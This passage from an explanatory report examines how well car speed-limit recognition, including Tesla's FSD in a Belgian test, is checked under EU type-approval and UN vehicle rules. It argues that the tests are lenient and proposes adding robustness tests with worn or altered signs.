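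Neither measure identifies the cause of an error. Al-Ani attributed some of the Tesla's errors to poorer map data in the countryside and others to LED signs. A map error and a camera error lower the score by the same amount, even though they need different repairs.

### A Tesla in Brussels

A smaller test in Belgium provides better evidence about causes. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system can do most of the driving, but the driver must watch constantly and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW had approved it in April 2026, and Belgium followed.

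The group drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km. The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* gives the period as 17:00 on 20 July to 10:00 on 22 July, so the three-day test lasted 41 hours. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, a Czech article, describes the method in the most detail. The systematic part of the test covered 29 road segments in the Brussels region with a 30 km/h limit. The car drove some of them more than once, for a total of 59 passes. The driver had selected the standard mode, set the permitted speed offset to zero and switched off a function called Contextual Max Speed, so these settings did not instruct the car to exceed the limit. The roads were dry.

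FSD exceeded the limit in 16 of the 29 segments (55%) on Brussels' 30 km/h streets. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) gives an average of 44 km/h for those 16 segments, which is an average of top speeds, since Auto.cz explains that the group recorded the highest speed in each segment. These top speeds are well over the limit, but the car's average speed on these streets was lower than the 44 km/h that most press reports repeat. If the car stayed at or below 30 km/h in the other 13 segments, its average top speed across all 29 was at most 38 km/h.

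The number of passes may also affect the 55%. If one fast pass was enough to count a segment, a segment driven twice had two chances to be counted. A car that exceeds the limit on a third of its passes, with each pass independent, would do so at least once on 56% of the segments it drives twice.

In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, the car drove too fast in 5 of 12 places, with an average top speed of about 26 km/h, and displayed a higher limit in two thirds of the places. It did not display the correct 30 km/h limit in any of six cycle streets. Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists in these streets, but the car tried to several times, and the driver sometimes had to intervene.

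### A sign read correctly and then overruled

The display was wrong more often than the car's speed. In about 90% of the 30 km/h segments, the car misinformed the driver about the limit, usually by displaying 50 km/h.

A Tesla's screen can show the sign the car has just read separately from the limit it treats as valid. In many segments, a 30 appeared briefly as the sign just read. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that a few seconds later the car showed 50 as the limit, although it had not passed another sign. Auto.cz adds that the car chose its speed by the higher value.

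In those segments, the camera had captured the sign, the detector had found it and the classifier had labelled it correctly, so the false 50 arose in a later step. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

At least three faults in the later steps could produce this pattern. The system may have used a limit of 50 from the map instead of the camera's reading. It may have dropped the 30 too early. An ordinary Belgian speed limit sign applies only until the next junction, but a zone sign applies until a sign ends the zone, so software that treated a zone sign as an ordinary one would return to a default after the first side street. Or the system may have matched the sign to a different road.

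The test footage could help distinguish these explanations. If the 50 always appears just after a junction, the system probably treats the zone sign as an ordinary one. If it appears a fixed time after the sign, regardless of the street layout, the map is a more likely cause. Testers could also enter the same zone by a route where the camera sees no sign. A 50 displayed there would have to come from a map or a default.

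Johanna.be also drove a Citroën C3 with a conventional sign recognition system on the same routes. Autoblog.nl reports that it read every sign correctly and always gave the limit as 30. This is a valuable control because it shows that the signs were legible and that a production car could display the right limit there. It does not show that the Citroën's system is better in general. A system that only displays the last sign it read would do very well on a route through clearly marked 30 zones, but would fail where a limit ends without a sign.

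### Responses and the weight of a small test

Johanna.be sent its report to RDW and the Flemish ministry responsible for the Belgian authorisation on 7 September 2026, and asked both to reconsider their approvals. It published the report on 24 September. Tesla did not answer questions from Reuters, whose article Claims Journal published as *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). RDW replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and that conclusions require a thorough evaluation of all the information and its context. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish ministry, described FSD as a learning system that adapts over time, and stressed that the driver remains fully responsible.

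None of these replies disputes the measurements. Pointing to the driver's responsibility is also a weak answer to a wrong display, because the driver is supposed to supervise the car and relies partly on the display to judge whether the car is right.

Earlier in September, Tesla had published its own European data, which Auto.cz says cover more than 100 million kilometres in five countries. Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas. It also says that FSD does not speed excessively and matches the surrounding traffic. Collision rates do not measure whether the displayed limit was correct, and a car that matches the surrounding traffic can still break a 30 km/h limit if everyone else does. Traffic does not fully explain the Belgian result, because in clearly marked 30 km/h zones where the car could drive freely, it exceeded the limit in 59% of cases, with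 an average top speed of nearly 46 km/h.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of its European safety data, acknowledges that the fleet-wide studies also do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers may switch FSD on where driving is easy.

The Belgian test also has limits. It used one car with one software version for less than two days, and the group chose the segments. Even if the 29 segments were a random sample of the region's 30 km/h streets, a result of 16 out of 29 would be compatible with a true share between about 38% and 72%. Johanna.be also wants a particular outcome, and it published the report less than two weeks before a planned EU vote on the system.

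Deliberate distortion is less likely because the group published films, reported the settings and software version, and credited the car with cautious and courteous behaviour towards pedestrians and cyclists. The finding about the display is the stronger one, since a few unlucky choices can hardly explain an error in about 26 of 29 segments. RDW could check it in a day with the same model and software.

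### How far to drive, and where

The amount of driving a test needs depends on the kind of error. Suppose a car displays a false speed limit once every 1,000 km on average, at random places. The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one such error in drives of various lengths. The Euro NCAP distances come from Autocar. *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the last distance, which Tesla had to complete before Belgium authorised FSD.

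| Test | Distance | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP's earlier road drive | 60 miles (97 km) | 9% |
| Johanna.be | about 400 km | 33% |
| Euro NCAP's new road drives | about 1,200 miles (1,930 km) | 85% |
| Thatcham, one car, if all drove equally far | 1,500 miles (2,410 km) | 91% |
| Tesla's Belgian drives | 5,000 km | 99% |

A short drive can be enough to measure frequent errors if the tester counts how many speed limit changes the car misses. Euro NCAP called the speed assistance of both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series "adequate", and the BMW's rating also covers the i5. If the limit changes every 2 km and Thatcham's rates are correct, the MG would miss about 12 changes in 60 miles and the BMW about 5. If the engineers had counted changes, even that drive would usually have shown that the MG misses more of them.

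Driving farther helps much less in finding an error tied to a particular kind of place. The Tesla displayed the wrong limit in most of the 30 km/h zones that Johanna.be tried, so an afternoon in such zones would reveal a fault that thousands of kilometres on motorways would miss. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 test runs of its own, but the total matters less here than how many runs passed through 30 km/h zones with someone checking the display.

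A tester can combine the two approaches by dividing the roads into types, such as motorways, country roads, 30 zones and school zones, and setting a minimum number of speed limit changes for each. Reporting results by type would keep a long motorway drive from hiding a failure in town. It would also make tests in different countries easier to compare, since the mix of roads would no longer affect the score.

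## What European type approval tests

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the European Union without type approval, a certification that the vehicle type meets legal requirements. For intelligent speed assistance, approval depends on three recognition tests in Annex I of Regulation 2021/1958. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2023 but left these tests unchanged. A car has to read at least three numerical speed limit signs, respond correctly to at least three signs that imply a limit, such as a motorway sign, and display the right limit for 90% of a long drive on public roads. None of the tests requires it to read a damaged, dirty or deliberately altered sign.

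### Who decides what

The technical service runs the tests, and a national approval authority grants the approval. The technical service chooses the numerical signs by itself, but the manufacturer has a say in most other decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical signs and where they stand | Technical service | 4.1.2, 4.1.3.1 |
| Public road or test track | Manufacturer and technical service | 4.1.3.1 |
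| Laboratory instead of track | Manufacturer and technical service | 4.1.4 |
| Use of existing signs for implied limits | Technical service, at the manufacturer's request | 4.2.3.1 |
| Route of the long drive | Manufacturer, technical service and authority | 3.4.2.5.3 |
| End of the drive before 400 km | Manufacturer and technical service | 4.3.1.5 |

The manufacturer therefore knows the outline of the route before the drive. Under point 3.4.2.5.3, whether the car passes or fails must depend on its technical performance, not on an "extreme route choice". This rules out both a route made up of easy motorway and one chosen to include the places where recognition is likely to fail.

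Under point 5.5.2, if a system relies on machine learning, the technical service has to take this into account when it assesses the car's reliability on the road. It also has to permit a preparatory drive longer than the usual maximum of 100 km, as long as the length is reasonable and the preparation avoids the test route. A longer drive makes sense for a system that adjusts itself as it drives. But a classifier whose values the developers fixed before installation fails mainly on images unlike its training data, and a longer preparatory drive does not reveal such failures. The ban on the test route applies only to preparing the car, so it does not stop a manufacturer from checking its map along that route.

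### Three signs that are not in the map

The first test, in point 4.1, is meant to show that a car recognises temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. The technical service selects at least three different signs with a number, including a conventional sign and a variable message sign (an electronic sign that can show different limits). It places them so that the car never has more than one in view. Their positions must not be in the car's map at the start of the test.

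The car drives in the middle of the lane and passes each sign faster than the limit shown on it. It must have an unobstructed view of the sign for at least one second. The display must show the correct limit no later than 2.0 seconds after a reference point on the car passes the sign. Below 20 km/h, the limit must appear within 10 m instead.

The car must read every sign correctly, but point 4.1.4 does not require more than one pass per sign. Three correct readings are weak evidence of a low error rate.

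Keeping the signs out of the map rules out a system that only repeats stored limits. The test certifies the displayed limit but does not establish that the car has a working sign classifier, because point 4.1.2 also accepts real-time information from other vehicles. Point 4.1.3.1 even allows other cars on the test route to supply this information to a car without a camera.

On a public road, the test signs must differ from those normally there or be "temporarily modified ones", which could mean existing signs changed to show a different number. The modification cannot be a misleading pattern, because every test sign must still conform to the national standard and show no significant damage.

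The manufacturer can ask to run the test in other conditions, and the technical service can agree. In the track test of speed control, point 4.5.2.1.3 allows such changes only if the new conditions are the worst case. The recognition test has no such restriction, so a manufacturer could ask for a test in rain or with worn signs but has no reason to.

### Signs that mean different things in different countries

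The second test, in point 4.2, covers at least three implicit signs, which show either no number or a crossed-out number. Examples are the signs for the start of a motorway, the entry to a town and the end of a limit. The car has to recognise the sign and also know which limit it implies in that country.

Annex II of the regulation catalogues these signs for 29 countries, including Norway and Switzerland. For each sign and vehicle category, it gives the limit the car should adopt. The table shows some entries for passenger cars, in km/h. Those for Belgium and Bulgaria come from the regulation as amended, and the others from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/...* (2021), the last part of the original catalogue.

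| Country | Start of motorway | Start of residential zone | Entry to a built-up area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 120 | 20 | 50, or 30 if the car can identify the region |
| Bulgaria | 140 | 20 | 50 |
| Slovenia | 130 | 30 | 50 |
| Slovakia | 130 | 20 | 50 |
| Finland | No implied limit | 20 | 50 |
| Sweden | No implied limit | 5 | No implied limit |
| Norway | No implied limit | 5 | No sign listed |

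The 5 in Sweden and Norway stands for "walking speed", which the law there does not express as a number. A system that needs to know the country may detect it automatically or let the driver select it. If a driver took a car with a manual country setting from Bulgaria to Belgium and forgot to change the setting, the car could recognise a motorway sign correctly and still display 140 instead of 120.

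In some cases, the catalogue lets a car pass when it displays a limit other than the legal one. For example, the default urban limit in the Brussels region is 30 km/h, but the entry for Belgian towns allows a car that cannot identify the region to display 50 after a town sign, and point 4.3.2 counts this as correct. This exception does not apply to the Tesla in the Belgian test, which displayed 50 after reading a sign with a 30 on it, because the catalogue gives only 30 for such a sign.

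The catalogue also requires variable message signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that a camera can capture the image. An LED sign that flashes more slowly may look steady to a person but be partly dark in a short camera exposure. LED signs caused some of the Tesla's errors in Thatcham's drives. A car can pass the approval test with a fast sign and still have trouble with slower ones on the road.

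There may be no separate test of implicit signs. At the manufacturer's request, the technical service may use existing signs along the route of the long drive, and the results of that drive are then accepted under point 4.2.4.2.

### The drive on public roads

The third test, in point 4.3, measures distance-based accuracy. The route is a single loop of 400 km on public roads in the EU. At least 25% of the distance must be on urban roads, at least 25% on non-urban roads and at least 25% on motorways or similar roads. At least 15% must be in darkness. A stretch that the car drives twice in the same direction counts only once. The technical service may accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the test.

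Under point 3.4.2.5.2, the car must be correct for at least 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road. The 80% rule prevents good results on motorways from making up for a complete failure in town, but it still permits large errors in particular places. Suppose a 400 km route has 100 km of urban roads, 20 km of them in 30 km/h zones. A car that displayed 50 in every one of these zones and was right everywhere else would pass, with exactly 80% in town and 95% overall.

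The long drive also does not test precisely how soon a new limit appears. Point 4.3.2 requires only a check that the car adopts each limit at "a reasonable distance" before or after the place where it begins to apply. The 2.0-second figure applies to the tests of individual signs.

The manufacturer and the technical service may end the drive after more than 300 km if the running result has varied by no more than 5% either way over the last 50 km. This condition is loose because a running average changes slowly after such a long distance. A car that has been correct for 95% of the first 250 km can be wrong for 17.5 of the next 50 km and still have a running result of 90%, which meets both the condition and the pass mark.

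### Signs and conditions that do not count

The recognition requirements apply only to signs in good condition. Point 3.4.2.2.2 limits them to signs that:

- have the design, size and position that national standards prescribe
- show no significant damage, such as fading, weak reflection, bending, cracking or vandalism
- have nothing covering them even partly, such as leaves, snow or dirt

Point 3.4.2.2.3 adds that the car needs a clear view of the sign for one second, with no direct blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain, snow or other weather that affects visibility. Darkness is not excluded, so the car also has to read signs at night.

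On the long drive, point 5.3 excludes further stretches from the calculation, including those after a missing or rotated sign, a sign whose position would confuse a driver new to the road, or a sign with ambiguous extra information about lanes, vehicle types or times of day. Signs that a country introduces or gives a new meaning do not count for the first 12 months. For limits that depend on the time of day or year, point 3.4.2.3.2 lets the car assume the most common condition.

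Under point 5.3.6, a manufacturer may ask, case by case, for correct results at excluded signs to count, while incorrect results at those signs remain excluded. Suppose 40 km of a 400 km drive follow signs partly hidden by branches, and the car is correct for 30 km of those 40 km and for 322 km of the other 360 km.

| Stretches in the calculation | Correct / total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 352 / 400 km | 88.0%, fail |
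| Without the hidden signs | 322 / 360 km | 89.4%, fail |
| With only the successes at hidden signs added | 352 / 390 km | 90.3%, pass |

The Commission justifies this option mainly as a way to credit cars that combine a camera, satellite positioning and digital maps, which it considers the most reliable design. A map can supply the limit where leaves hide the sign, but the calculation counts successes at hidden signs without counting failures at similar ones.

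False readings affect the result only through the distance driven while the wrong limit is displayed. If the technical service agrees, the manufacturer can exclude that distance when the car responded to a very realistic sign that did not apply to the road. A lifelike picture of a speed limit sign at the roadside might qualify. The pictures in the tests by Ma and colleagues probably would not, because most people did not see a real sign in them.

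### Documents for the remaining signs and countries

The catalogue lists 13 numerical speed limits for Slovakia, from 20 to 140 km/h. A technical service that tested there would have to try only three of them. The manufacturer covers the remaining numerical and implicit signs, in Slovakia and all the other countries, with documents that become part of the test file.

For road performance in other countries, point 3.4.2.5.4 requires the manufacturer to identify challenging situations and show by analysis how the system meets the requirements in them. If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must also assess the map's reliability throughout the EU. The technical service then judges whether the manufacturer has taken "reasonable and adequate steps".

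This sensibly avoids repeating the drive in every country, and a manufacturer's own tests may cover far more kilometres than any technical service could. But the technical service judges the manufacturer's account of its work, not how the system performs on signs the service has chosen. The requirement to analyse challenging situations also refers to point 3.4.2.5.1, which has the same exclusions for damaged signs and bad weather, so a manufacturer can fulfil it without analysing any faded signs.

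### A general duty to minimise errors

Point 2.2 is broader than the tests because it requires manufacturers to design the system "to avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions", which include rain, faded signs and signs behind branches. The detailed requirements also apply "at least" under the favourable conditions, which suggests that good performance in other conditions is desirable too.

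An authority could therefore argue that a car which fails on slightly worn signs violates point 2.2, even if it has passed all three tests. But point 2.2 sets no error rate and no procedure for measuring one, so the authority would have to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have achieved fewer errors, for example because competing cars recognise the same signs. The manufacturer could reply that its system meets every specific requirement. The duty in point 2.2 is a weak basis for refusing approval. It would be a better reason to add a test, because the test would measure something the regulation already requires.

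### Fourteen years of reliability

Point 3.4.2.5.5 requires the manufacturer to maintain the car's reliability for at least 14 years after it is built. The standard is the same as in the long drive, 90% of the total distance and 80% on each road type, again excluding damaged signs and bad weather.

If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. After that, it may charge a reasonable fee, so an owner who does not pay may drive with an increasingly outdated map for the other seven years. Checks on production and on cars already on the market would not reveal this, because under point 5.6 they take into account the latest update available, whether or not owners have installed it.

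Periodic vehicle inspections do not test recognition either. Under point 3.3, an inspector must be able to check the failure warning light and, where the car's technology allows, the system's function and software through an electronic interface. The light comes on for faults the system can detect, such as a blocked camera, so it stays off when the classifier misclassifies a 50 sign as 60 with high confidence.

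Inspections could at least find detectable faults in ageing cars. At the start of 2026, a revision of the inspection rules was moving towards adoption, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), which campaigns for safer roads. The European Parliament and the member states have since reached a provisional agreement. According to ETSC's *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026), the agreement leaves out yearly checks for older cars, which are the most likely to have worn cameras and outdated software. ETSC considers the agreement the bare minimum for road safety.

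### Data about drivers, not accuracy

Under Article 4, manufacturers also had to report how much of the time or distance cars travelled with the system on or off, how often drivers observed or overrode the perceived limit, and how long drivers left the system on before switching it off. Approval authorities had to combine these data and send them to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years.

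None of these figures measures whether the displayed limit was correct. Overriding is an ambiguous sign of error because a driver may press the pedal harder either to override a false 30 km/h limit on a 90 km/h road or to exceed a correct one. A privacy rule, point 2.4.2, prohibits the system from continuously recording specific speeding incidents beyond what it needs to function or what other EU approval rules require. Manufacturers could still report how often the camera and the map disagreed without recording any driver's speed, but Article 4 did not require this.

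The Commission will need this kind of information because *Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), a provision of the parent vehicle safety regulation, 2019/2144, requires it to evaluate the "accuracy and error rate" of speed assistance under real driving conditions. The Commission cannot determine these from the Article 4 data, so it will have to use tests or additional data from manufacturers.

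### The stricter draft of 2020

An earlier version of the regulation had two accuracy requirements that the final text lacks. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/...* (2020), a draft that survives with ETSC's edits and comments, required the system to give the correct limit after 90% of the signs the car passed and allowed no more than two false readings per 100 km.

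| Requirement | Draft of 2020 | ETSC's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct limit after passing a sign | 90% of signs | 99% of signs | No minimum |
| False readings per 100 km | At most 2 | At most 2, including those from map errors | No maximum |
| Correct limit by distance | 90% | 99% | 90%, and 80% on each road type |
| Time to determine the limit | 2.0 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Numerical signs tested | 5 | 10 | 3 |
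| Implicit signs tested | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Situations with several signs in view | None | 5 | None |
| Reliability maintained | 10 years after production of the type ends | Until the car is scrapped | 14 years after manufacture |

The final text is stricter only in its minimum for each type of road. The other changes make it easier for a car to pass if it misses new limits but soon corrects itself. In 2026, Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani proposed a minimum of 90%, counted by events, which is much the same as the standard the Commission had dropped.

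ETSC also objected to changes the Commission had made before this draft. The first draft had allowed the car only 10 m after a sign, or 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h, and ETSC called the change to two seconds a serious weakening. The required clear view of a sign had also grown from half a second to a full second, although ETSC noted that the Commission itself had seen no technical reason for this.

One of ETSC's proposals was an additional test with several signs in view at once, including signs that do not give a speed limit. This would have tested whether the car can choose the sign that applies to it. The speed limit signs would still have had to be undamaged and uncovered. ETSC did not propose a test for worn or altered signs.

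### Arguments for and against a lenient test

The best argument for a lenient test is repeatability. Type approval decides whether a company may sell a car, so two technical services should reach the same result for the same model. Fog and heavy rain are hard to reproduce, and a manufacturer could reasonably object if its car failed on a wet day and a competitor's passed on a dry one.

A score based on counting signs also depends partly on chance. If a 400 km route has 200 independent speed limit changes, a car that is right 92% of the time in the long run has about a one in eight chance of scoring below 90% on the test. A car with a long-run rate of 88% has more than a one in five chance of passing. The distance-based measure depends on the same missed signs, so it also varies from route to route. With either measure, a longer route or a margin around the threshold would make wrong results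 less likely.

Repeatability is also a poor reason to exclude worn signs, because a technical service can store a faded sign and put it up under the same conditions for every car. European rules already include tests for worn tyres, which the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) lists among the requirements that took effect for all new cars and vans in July 2026.

Another argument is that manufacturers should not be held responsible for poor signage, because road authorities decide where signs stand and when to replace them. This justifies leaving out signs that a careful driver could not read either, but not faded or dented signs that people can still read easily, because drivers will expect the car to read those too.

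Cost is a weaker argument. Driving in bad weather in several countries would be expensive, and manufacturers would probably pass the cost on to buyers. But measuring accuracy at each speed limit change would add little to the cost of the existing drive. To calculate the distance-based result, the technical service already needs to know where each limit begins and what the car displayed there.

A lenient test can also approve systems that annoy drivers, who then switch them off. ETSC used this argument in 2020 to support its 99% threshold, and Al-Ani told Auto Express that the regulation "doesn't properly reflect what a real customer will accept". FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* quotes Thatcham's chief executive, Jonathan Hewett, making the same point. The regulation requires the system to switch itself on again at every start, but a driver who no longer trusts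 it can switch it off each time.

### Reviews and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1122* (2025) changed the parent regulation in June 2025. The change concerns developments in United Nations vehicle regulations, not the recognition tests in Regulation 2021/1958. In December 2025, the Commission proposed further changes to the parent regulation and three others in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which aims to simplify technical requirements and testing procedures.

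In a briefing on the proposal, ETSC (2026) argues that vehicle safety standards should reflect the latest technology, and rejects weaker standards for electric vans. The standards date from 2019 and are due for review in 2027. In its response to the Commission's mid-point report on road safety, ETSC (2026) welcomes the commitment to carry out that review. The review is the most obvious opportunity to restore a measure at speed limit changes or to add worn signs to the tests.

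The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining a stronger form of speed assistance that would slow cars automatically when they exceed the limit. 24 Chasa's *ЕС въвежда система, която автоматично спира колите при превишена скорост*, a Bulgarian article based on a report in The Telegraph, says the plans are still exploratory and a Commission spokesperson stressed that there is no final proposal, so The Leader's headline overstates them. The system could reduce engine power to keep drivers within the limit, with a temporary override for emergencies.

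The present test would be much harder to defend if cars enforced the speed limits they displayed. A car can pass after displaying a wrong limit for 40 km of a 400 km drive, which is tolerable mainly because the driver can ignore the warning or press the accelerator harder. With enforcement, a false limit of 30 km/h on a 90 km/h road could hold the car far below the speed of the traffic behind it.

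## Other laws and ratings that could require robustness testing

Laws other than the ISA regulation could also require tests with worn or altered signs. These laws cover cybersecurity, software updates, assisted driving, artificial intelligence and defects in cars already on the road. Consumer ratings, which set their own standards, could do the same. Most of these laws and ratings already affect sign recognition, but usually through a general duty rather than a specific test.

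### Cybersecurity and software updates

UN vehicle regulations apply in the countries that have adopted them, which include the EU states, the United Kingdom and Japan but not the United States. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to assess the risks to each vehicle type, take protective measures and test whether those measures work. An annex lists the threats the assessment must cover.

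This list covers manipulated sensor input only to a limited extent. It includes forged messages, such as false satellite positioning signals, and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. A false position could make a car adopt the speed limit of another road, so the list covers one way of corrupting the perceived speed limit. It does not mention altered road signs, which send the car no message and leave its camera working normally.

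The manufacturer also has to consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask how it had assessed the published attacks on sign recognition. The manufacturer might reply that such attacks are too unlikely to matter, and the regulation sets no recognition rate that would settle the disagreement. Adding an entry for objects designed to mislead a camera, with a required protective measure, would close this gap because the manufacturer would have to test the measure. The test would still cover only deliberate alterations, not signs that have faded in the sun.

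Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to determine, before releasing a software update, whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the car may need an extension of its approval. The requirement covers updates that change how a car determines the speed limit. A retrained classifier could recognise more signs overall but no longer read some faded ones. The ISA tests would not reveal this loss because they use only undamaged signs. Regulation 156 could require manufacturers to repeat a robustness test whenever an update changes the classifier, but another regulation would first have to define that test.

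### Speed limits in the rules for assisted driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. These systems must display the speed limit continuously, signal when the car exceeds it, and reduce their own maximum speed when the limit falls. They must not let the driver set a default offset above the limit.

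The duty to get the speed limit right is weaker. The system "shall aim to determine" the limit for its lane, and the regulation uses this wording only for requirements that a system cannot always meet. According to the introduction, full compliance with traffic rules may also not be possible because the rules vary so much between countries, and the driver's continued involvement compensates for this. This reasoning works less well for speed limits than for most other rules, because the driver may rely on a display that shows the same wrong limit.

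The manufacturer has to describe what the system can detect and under which conditions. Suggested headings include weather, light and traffic control facilities. If the system cannot detect that it has exceeded one of its declared limits, the manufacturer has to justify why it is still safe. A classifier that confidently misreads a faded sign has failed to detect such a limit, so an authority could already ask for this justification.

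The structure of the physical tests would also suit a robustness test. In a base test, the manufacturer declares the limits of the conditions the system can handle, and the authority checks them. Extended tests then vary the conditions to see whether the system's behaviour changes unreasonably. For signs, the base test could use a clean sign, and the extended tests could use the same sign faded, tilted or partly covered. The listed tests are a minimum, and the authority may add others.

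However, the authority does few runs. It runs each base test at least twice and repeats it once if one of the two runs fails. Two successes are enough to pass. A system that succeeds in 70% of independent runs would pass this part 78% of the time, and one that succeeds in half of them would pass half the time. The manufacturer also has to document a success rate of at least 90%, so the authority depends heavily on the manufacturer's own data.

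Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to report at least once a year after approval. The report must include the share of the distance driven with a driver-set speed above the limit the system had determined, but not how often that limit was wrong. Requiring the second figure as well would be a modest change, although the manufacturer would need an independent record of the true limits to calculate it.

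GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an April 2026 proposal for a further amendment that would clarify the testing requirements and repeatability for algorithms that do not follow fixed rules. Repeatability matters for sign recognition because a learned system may read the same worn sign correctly on one run and not on the next.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

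RDW granted Tesla's FSD, which Johanna.be tested in Brussels, a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026). RDW used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on type approval, which lets an authority approve a new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. The manufacturer must explain the conflict and present test results showing at least the level of safety that those requirements provide.

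*ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), explains the conflict between end-to-end systems and Regulation 171. A traditional system senses, plans and acts in separate steps, while an end-to-end system uses one large model to turn sensor data into commands for the car. This makes an end-to-end system hard to hold to specific limits and hard to assess with repeatable tests. A sign may also influence the car's speed without changing the speed limit shown on the screen, so anyone testing its response to signs has to record both.

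Tesla asked for five exemptions. Four concern manoeuvres the system starts by itself, reminders to hold the wheel, the driver's state and sideways acceleration. The fifth lets FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit surrounding traffic. To support the fifth exemption, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic, and in 99.9% of cases it drove no faster than the fastest surrounding vehicle.

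This analysis assumes the detected limit is correct. If FSD reads a 30 km/h zone as 50 and drives at 45, it has not exceeded the detected limit, so the drive is excluded from the sample. The study would miss the main error that Johanna.be found in Brussels.

RDW reports that it did more than 3,000 hours of its own testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather, and that its data experts independently reviewed Tesla's statistics. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe. RDW cannot always publish details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Its explanation contains no results for sign recognition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests included faded signs or how the car responded to them.

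After the approval, RDW increased the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly. In June, it reported that nearly 40,000 cars with FSD had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". A wrong speed limit would probably not count as an incident. Regulation 171, for example, defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that injures someone or triggers an airbag or similar protection.

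Article 39 lets an authority ask for more evidence than RDW's published explanation suggests it did. A car that is allowed to exceed the detected speed limit poses a different risk if that limit is often wrong, so RDW could have asked for recognition rates on worn and partly covered signs as evidence for the fifth exemption. This would not have required a change in the law, but it would apply only to cars that need an exemption, and most cars with sign recognition do not.

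### Objections and a delayed vote

The approval will cover the whole EU only if at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population, support it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. Until then, each state can accept the Dutch approval for its own roads. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* reports that Slovenia did so without testing the system. One authority's choice of tests can therefore determine which systems are available to drivers in a dozen countries.

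Several of the objections concern speed. In emails found by Reuters and described by InsideEVs, Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency argued that FSD should not be allowed to exceed the speed limit, and a Finnish official asked how it would cope with ice and snow. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that France was also concerned about speeding and driver attention, and would not authorise the system as it stood. Germany objected to the name "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla changed to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October.

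Under a compromise between Tesla and Germany, drivers can now set FSD to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. This reduces deliberate speeding but doesn't address misread signs. If the car takes the limit on a 30 km/h street to be 50 km/h, a 10% offset still lets it drive at 55 km/h. In Johanna.be's test, the car often drove too fast even with the offset at zero.

Another objection is that the committee meets in private and gives road safety experts no formal way to take part, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*. ETSC also cites a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. After a parliamentary debate the next day, RDW published its account of how it had checked the data. Without the underlying results, nobody outside the process can judge how well that check worked.

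The vote that Tesla had expected on 6 October 2026 did not take place. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* explains that the agenda allowed only 25 minutes to continue the discussion. The committee then moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a vote at that meeting as possible.

*Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that 12 states had accepted the Dutch approval by late November. Three more votes from small countries would not be enough, because the 12 states have only about 29% of the EU's population. Germany has said that it will support approval, which would bring the share to about 47%. If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end too, according to the Danish road authority,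 cited by TechCentral.ie.

Gouweleeuw and Mostert expect the approval to lead to a public discussion of new or amended rules for this technology, under Article 40 of the same regulation. That discussion would be a good opportunity to add a robustness test, because the new rules would apply to every manufacturer with a similar system.

### Checks on cars already on sale in Europe

Regulation 2018/858 also requires member states to test cars after approval. Each year, a country's market surveillance authority must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with 2.8 million new registrations must run at least 70 tests to cover emissions, brakes, lights and everything else. The European Commission can also run its own tests and impose fines of up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.

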